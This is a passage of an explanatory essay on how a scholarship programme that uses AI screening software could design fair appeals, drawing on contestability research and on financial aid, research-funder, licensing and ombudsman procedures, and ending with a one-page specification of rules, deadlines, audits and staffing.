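The law professors Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should give people an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulating the systems as a whole. They classify appeal systems along two axes, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. A rule fixes details such as deadlines in advance, while a standard establishes only that people may contest a decision and leaves the details to whoever applies it later. A procedural system sets out how to complain, and a substantive one also fixes the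 grounds on which a complaint should succeed. The scholarship programme could write any of the four combinations:

| | Standard | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | "You may ask us to reconsider." | "Appeal within 21 days and we will answer within 45." |
| Substantive | "We will reverse any unfair refusal." | "Appeal within 21 days. If your documents show an income below $60,000, we will pay the award." |

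A standard can cover problems nobody foresaw, but the programme decides what the standard means. The student with the misread bank statement is best off with the substantive rule, because she can hold the programme to it. Nobody could write an equally precise rule for the quality of an essay, so appeals about merit have to rely more on procedure.

### What existing procedures allow

Federal Student Aid's *Special Cases* explains that financial aid officers at American universities can use "professional judgment" to change the data that go into the federal aid formula, but not the formula itself. If a parent earned $50,000 in 2024 and has since lost the job, the officer can lower the recorded income. A university may turn down individual requests, but it may not have a policy of turning them all down.

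Research funders are much stricter about appeals. The European Research Council's *ERC Rules for Submission and Evaluation* let applicants challenge how the funder applied its procedure, but not the scientific judgement of a properly qualified panel. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, accepts four grounds in its *Appeals of Initial Scientific Review*: bias, a conflict of interest, a lack of expertise on the panel, and factual errors that could have substantially altered the outcome. Both can let a result stand despite a proven error if the error probably did not change it.

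Appeals over professional licenses are closer to trials. If a California licensing board refuses someone a license, that person can request a hearing, usually before an administrative law judge who hears witnesses and proposes a decision. The board can reject the proposal and decide the case itself.

| Procedure | What the applicant can challenge | New evidence | Who decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
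| US financial aid | Data, but not the formula | Yes | The university's aid officer | A new aid calculation |
| European Research Council | Procedure and eligibility | Not about scientific merit | The official in charge, advised by an internal committee | A partial or full re-evaluation |
| NIH | Four kinds of flaw in the review | No | An advisory council | A new review of the same application |
| English school exams | Marking errors | No | A reviewer at the exam board | A corrected mark |
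| California licences | The grounds for refusal | Yes, including witnesses | The board, usually after a judge's proposal | A licence, sometimes with conditions |

The scholarship programme should handle appeals about income the way financial aid officers do, and appeals about essays the way funders do. A hearing with witnesses would be excessive for a $5,000 award that depends on two bank statements. A hearing makes more sense when a board refuses a licence because it doubts the applicant's honesty.

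### Notice and access to the file

The refusal letter should give specific reasons, the appeal link and the deadline. The programme also has to decide when the time limit starts. The European Research Council counts 30 days from when an applicant opens the notification online, and treats an unopened notification as read after ten days. This protects applicants who are travelling without letting them postpone the deadline indefinitely.

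The programme could show applicants their file automatically or only on request. Automatic access costs more to set up and needs care with parents' financial data, but it reaches students who don't suspect a mistake and so wouldn't ask for the file. An online account could show the student the uploaded bank statement next to the deposits that the software counted. If the statement is from a parent's bank account, the parent could control access to it.

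*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) suggests going further and letting people test the model with different inputs. A student could enter the corrected figure of $52,000 and see whether she would have qualified. If not, she can skip the appeal. Unlimited tests would help people reverse-engineer an essay-scoring model, so the programme might allow five tries, and only for facts the applicant can document.

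Some people will want to talk to someone before they appeal. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each was shown a fictional letter from the city, which used AI to investigate illegal rentals, accusing them of one. They wanted to discuss the information with officials and outside advisers, get help with their objection, and know who was responsible for the decision. These were homeowners reacting to an imaginary accusation, so students may have different priorities. Still, a phone line is easy to justify. If an appeal takes a reviewer 90 minutes and a call takes ten, the line breaks even on staff time when one call in nine prevents a pointless appeal.

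### Filing without a lawyer

Telling people they may appeal is not enough. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey of people who had posts removed by social media platforms. Among the 230 who appealed, some said the platform had mentioned the option without explaining how to use it. Another 245 did not appeal, and some of them did not know how or expected no reply.

The scholarship appeal form needs only a box for what is wrong, a place to upload documents, and a way to ask for help. The student should not have to name the correct legal ground. NIH treats a letter that does not meet its criteria for an appeal as a "grievance" and handles it under a different procedure. Experienced researchers can learn such distinctions, but an 18-year-old who writes "this is unfair, we don't earn that much" has given the programme enough to start looking into the decision.

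Conditions on filing can deter people with good cases. NIH requires an authorised official at the researcher's institution to agree to the appeal, so a researcher whose university does not want to annoy a funder may be unable to file one. NIH also refuses to review a resubmitted application while an appeal on the original is pending, so appealing delays anyone who could simply improve the proposal and try again. English exam boards charge for reviews and refund the fee if the grade changes. A refundable fee discourages weak appeals, but also deters students who cannot risk the money, so a scholarship for poorer families should not charge one.

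Time limits for appeals vary widely. PSI's *Redress Procedure*, for a fellowship programme at a Swiss research institute, gives applicants seven working days. A short limit speeds up decisions but favours people who already have their documents and know whom to ask. The scholarship programme could allow 21 days and accept later appeals from students with a good reason, such as illness.

### Sorting appeals by type of error

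Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a deployer's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. The data about the applicant, such as her income, may be wrong. She may have relevant evidence that the system didn't use, such as drafts that show she wrote an essay herself. Or several equally good models may produce different results for her.

Disagreement between models needs some explanation. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the programme trains 100 versions of an essay-scoring model that differ only in such choices and perform equally well. For one applicant, 30 versions recommend an award and 70 a refusal. If she should get the award, 70 versions are wrong, and if she should not, 30 are. A version picked at random is therefore wrong about her with a probability of at least

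min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

This does not mean the decision to refuse her has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusing her was correct, all 70 versions that refused her were right. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to read the essay, but not to give her the award without reading it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also counts a model's uncertainty about a case as useful information for an appeal, even though that uncertainty doesn't explain the decision.

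The programme can sort its appeals by what has to happen next:

- **Wrong data:** a reviewer corrects the figure and decides again.
- **Missing evidence:** a reviewer decides whether the rules allow it to count.
- **Faulty procedure:** staff repeat the step that went wrong, such as an assessment by someone with a conflict of interest.
- **Disputed judgement:** a new reader looks at the essay only if there is a specific sign of error, such as a missing page or wide disagreement between models.

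Sorting appeals into groups saves time because essay experts don't have to check bank transfers. But a good appeal can fail if a careless sorter puts it in the wrong group. Sorters therefore shouldn't be able to reject appeals on their own, and a reviewer who finds a different problem should be free to deal with it.

### The review itself

When an appeal disputes a fact, the reviewer should make a fresh decision. Requiring an "obvious" software error would only add an obstacle, because she can read the two documents that determine the answer herself. When an appeal disputes a judgment of merit, she should first look for an error, because a fresh decision gives people who appeal a second chance that other losing applicants do not get.

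New evidence raises a similar problem. An applicant who could improve her essay on appeal would have more time than everyone else. NIH avoids this by reviewing the original application again without changes, and the *Appeals Policy and Procedures for Applicants* from its heart and lung institute (NHLBI) tells researchers not to cite material that was not in the original. Under that restriction, the student's appeal would fail, because her proof is a savings statement that nobody had asked for. A better rule would let her submit any document that shows her family's finances on the closing date, but not a better essay written afterwards.

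The programme must decide separately whether later events count. American aid officers can take account of a parent's job loss because they are meant to measure what a family can afford now. A scheme with a fixed budget might set one cut-off date for everyone, which is easier to administer but hard on a family that loses its income a week later.

It must also decide who has to prove what. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the organisation using AI, not the person contesting, should have to show that a decision was fair. The programme cannot obtain the parents' savings statement without their help, so the student has to send it. But once she has shown where the $26,000 came from, the reviewer should need a reason to keep counting it as income, and she should not have to prove a general flaw in the software.

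The reviewer should be someone who did not approve the original refusals. The European Research Council's complaints committee must include staff who were not involved in the evaluation, and one of them must chair it, but the committee only makes recommendations. The scholarship programme can go further and let one reviewer reverse the refusal of a $5,000 award on her own authority. Requiring a manager's approval for each reversal would slow the process and pressure her to confirm refusals. A second reviewer could check a random tenth of all outcomes, including confirmed refusals.

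*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions to an Australian consultation, found that few submissions addressed whether review procedures designed for human decisions suit algorithmic ones. It raises the question of whether the reviewer should be able to rely on the information the software used. She needs the original documents, but seeing the software's conclusion too early can sway her. When she reviews an essay, the programme should hide the software's score until she has written down her own view.

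Hiding the figure is harder in an income appeal, because the student will probably quote it in the appeal letter ("you recorded $78,000"). It also matters less, because the reviewer can add up the earnings herself. She should do that first, then compare her total with the software's and find out which deposits explain the difference. Finding those deposits takes a few extra minutes, but without that step the programme would correct one student's income and never learn about the savings transfers.

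### Deadlines that come before the bill

The programme should work backwards from the date students have to pay. Suppose fees are due on 20 August 2027. The programme sends its refusals on 1 June and accepts appeals until 22 June. Reviewers finish by 6 August, which gives them 32 working days and leaves two weeks to send the money. A student who appeals on the last day waits at most 45 days.

Exam boards show that ordinary reviews can be much faster, so the programme should answer simple income appeals as soon as they arrive. Students with earlier deadlines for accepting a university place should go first.

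Some cases will run late, and applicants often have to commit themselves before the decision. UC Merced's *Professional Judgment* page advises students to accept their initial aid package so that their bill is paid on time. A refused student has no package to accept, but the programme could make her a provisional award of $2,500 if her documents seem to put the family below the limit. Federal Student Aid has a limited version of this. A student who says she cannot provide her parents' data can receive a provisional calculation as an independent student, although a financial aid officer must still decide her status.

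A provisional payment may go to someone who later loses the appeal. If the programme paid 90 students, ten lost their appeals and five of those never repaid the money, it would cost the programme $12,500, but the other 80 students could enrol on time. Asking the university to postpone the bill would be cheaper, but universities may refuse. When the programme wants to withdraw an existing scholarship, it should normally keep paying until the review is over, because the student has already planned her year around the money.

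### The answer and an outside appeal

A useful answer to an appeal lists the documents the reviewer opened, responds to the applicant's argument and gives the result of the review. Confirming a refusal should take about as much work as reversing one, and Federal Student Aid requires financial aid officers to document their reasons in both cases.

If the student still disagrees, an outside body can review the case without having to protect the programme's reputation. In England and Wales, students can take complaints about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) after completing the university's own procedure. The OIA received 4,234 complaints in 2025 and took 81 days on average to process a case, down from 125 in 2023. That is a reasonable pace for an ombudsman, but a scholarship applicant who got her internal answer on 6 August and went to an equally fast body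 that day would hear back around 26 October.

The programme therefore has to be able to pay late, and it should agree in advance to pay the whole award if the applicant wins her outside appeal. A state programme could use an ombudsman or an administrative judge. Two private foundations could cheaply review each other's disputed cases, though each might be lenient with the other. The outside reviewer should be able to replace a decision about facts. For judgements of merit, it is more sensible to send the application back for another expert assessment, as the two research funders can.

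An outside body also needs a deadline for submitting complaints. The OIA has proposed giving students six months to complain instead of a year, according to Times Higher Education's *Ombudsman moots reducing time students have to complain* (2026). For scholarships, 30 days would be enough if the response to the internal appeal explains how to take the complaint to the outside body.

### When all the awards have gone

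In a competitive selection, the programme can pay a successful appellant from a reserve, revoke a winner's award, or offer only an apology and priority next year. Revoking the award of a winner who did nothing wrong creates a new grievance, so the programme should revoke an award only if the winner lied. It could make all results provisional until appeals end, but then 100 winners would have to wait because of a few disputes.

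A reserve is fairer, and it need not cost extra. Suppose a competition has 100 fellowships of $5,000 and expects six unsuccessful applicants a year to prove an error in their scores. Each has a one-in-four chance of rising above the lowest winner once the error is corrected, independently of the others. The probability that no more than two of them deserve a fellowship is

0.75⁶ + 6 × 0.25 × 0.75⁵ + 15 × 0.25² × 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.83

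If the competition announces 98 winners and keeps two fellowships back, the reserve will be large enough in about five years out of six. Keeping three back makes it large enough in 96% of years. After the appeals, any unused fellowships go to the next applicants on the ranked list, who lose only a few weeks. If the reserve runs out, the competition can pay the remaining successful appellants from the next year's budget.

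The European Research Council already keeps reserve lists of good proposals in case a winner withdraws or more money becomes available. Holding back a whole €800,000 grant is harder because it could delay a research team's work for months. For grants of that size, an appeal is most valuable before the panel meets, when a wrongly filtered proposal can be restored without a reserve.

### Reopening the cases of people who did not appeal

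Suppose 200 of the programme's 320 wrong refusals happened because the software counted transfers from savings as income. Fifty of those students appeal and win. If the programme corrects only those 50 decisions, the other 150 students lose $750,000 in scholarships because of a fault that its staff now understand.

An appeal procedure designed for individual circumstances will not help applicants who were refused because of a shared software error. Financial aid officers, for example, may use professional judgment only for circumstances that distinguish a student from others, not for conditions that affect a whole class of students. The programme therefore needs a separate rule requiring staff to search all refusals for the same pattern when a reviewer traces an error to the software. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues more generally that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic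 errors and save money in the long run.

In this case, staff could search the bank statements for deposits labelled as transfers. If the documents already prove the mistake, the programme should reverse the refusal without waiting for the student to ask. If they don't, the programme should ask her a precise question, such as whether a $4,000 deposit on 3 March came from another family account. Many of the students who ignored the appeal link would probably also ignore a general letter inviting all 4,000 to reapply.

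Sometimes the corrected software will show that the programme paid people who did not qualify. The programme should fix the rule for future awards but let honest recipients keep this year's money, since they have probably spent it on fees. It should also keep the original documents until all reopened cases are finished. Otherwise it may be unable to tell the wrong decisions from the right ones, as with the Dutch student grant fines.

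People other than the applicant can help find errors that recur across cases. *Contestable AI by Design*, a design framework for AI systems, includes third-party requests for intervention on behalf of individuals or groups. A school counsellor who sees the same strange income figure in five letters should be able to report it once for all five students.

Appeals will still miss faults that the people affected do not notice, so the programme should also audit the 3,736 refusals that nobody appealed. It could draw 200 at random as soon as the appeal deadline passes and have two people check each file separately. At five minutes per check, this takes about 34 hours. If the savings fault affects 150 of the unappealed refusals, the sample should contain about eight of them and will almost certainly contain at least one. A fault that affects only ten has a 42% chance of appearing in the sample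 at all, though a single well-documented appeal could reveal it.

### Appeals written by AI

Language models have made it easy to produce a long, formal complaint. In England, school leaders called the increase in AI-generated complaints from parents "completely unsustainable" in Tes' *Schools face ‘unsustainable’ rise in AI-generated complaints* (2025). The law firm CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* reports that many of these complaints are long, complex and confidently wrong about the law. In American student aid, administrators said in a survey that vague AI-written letters can also be a burden because they lead to more back-and-forth with families, according to Times Higher Education's *Students using AI to write financial aid appeals* (July 2026).

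These accounts come from the people who have to answer the letters, and they do not show how many extra appeals AI has caused. Complaints to the OIA rose 17% in 2025, but they had been rising for nine years, since well before ChatGPT. Wonkhe's *Complaints are going up and nobody knows why* calls the usual explanations guesses. It also notes that the OIA is examining whether universities with few complaints treat students well or merely have students who don't know their rights.

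More appeals could help the scholarship programme correct its mistakes, since three quarters of its wrongly refused students never appeal. For example, a chatbot could help a nervous student explain a $26,000 transfer and overturn a wrongful refusal. The programme should make appeal letters less important. Banning AI-written letters would achieve nothing, and the programme could not reliably detect them. A form that has fields for the wrong figure, the correct figure and the document that proves it would leave little room for ten pages of case law. For essays, the form could limit the explanation to 300 words. The programme could also offer its own AI assistant, which would ask for a missing bank statement before the student submits the appeal.

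### How many reviewers the programme needs

A review of 90 minutes might include ten minutes for sorting, 50 for reading the file and checking the evidence, 20 for writing the answer and ten for recording the cause of any error. The 264 appeals then require

264 × 1.5 = 396 hours

A reviewer who spends five hours a day on reviews, leaving the rest for calls, training and other work, can do 160 hours of review in 32 working days. The programme needs 396 hours of review, which is the work of about 2.5 reviewers, so it needs three.

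With only two, it would finish 213 appeals by 6 August and leave 51 students waiting. If valid appeals were spread evenly, about 15 of those students would be entitled to the money.

Three reviewers have 480 hours in total, of which 84 remain after the appeals. The audit takes 34 of those. The search for savings transfers would take the other 50 if it produces 200 files that need 15 minutes each. That would leave no slack, so the programme should train at least one more employee to step in when a reviewer is ill.

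If AI-written letters doubled the number of appeals, the reviews alone would take 792 hours. With the audit and the reopened cases, the total would be 876 hours, enough work for six reviewers. The programme should count the appeals every day during the three-week filing period. Appeals tend to bunch up near a deadline, but if the count were far above the expected level by the second week, the programme would still have time to borrow staff.

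### A specification for the scholarship programme

The following rules would fit on one page of the programme's handbook. They assume fees due on 20 August 2027.

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Notice, 1 June | Every refusal gives the recorded income, the limit, the appeal link, a phone number and the deadline. |
| Access to the file | The student or parent can see the uploaded documents and every deposit that the software counted, and can test a corrected income. |
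| Filing, until 22 June | The form is free and asks what is wrong and what proves it. Staff accept late appeals for good reason. |
| Grounds | Students can challenge data, missing evidence and procedure. A challenge to a judgement needs a specific sign of error. |
| Evidence | Any document counts if it shows the family's circumstances on the closing date. |
| Reviewer | A trained employee who did not approve the refusal opens the original documents, records her own finding before comparing it with the software's, and can reverse the refusal herself. |
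| Decision, by 6 August | Simple cases and students with early enrolment dates go first. No appeal takes more than 45 days. |
| Provisional award | If a case runs late and the documents appear to show eligibility, the programme pays $2,500 while the student waits. |
| Answer | The reviewer lists the evidence she opened, responds to the student's argument and explains how to appeal further. |
| Outside appeal | The student has 30 days to go to the state ombudsman, who can replace a decision about facts. The programme pays the full award if she wins. |
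| Similar cases | When a reviewer finds a software fault, staff search all refusals, reverse the proven errors and write to students whose documents are unclear. |
| Audit | Two people separately check 200 random refusals that nobody appealed, by 2 July. |
| Staff | Three reviewers work five review hours a day for 32 working days, with one trained substitute. |
| Responsibility | A named director can suspend the software, and publishes the audit's error rate beside the number of appeals and reversals. |
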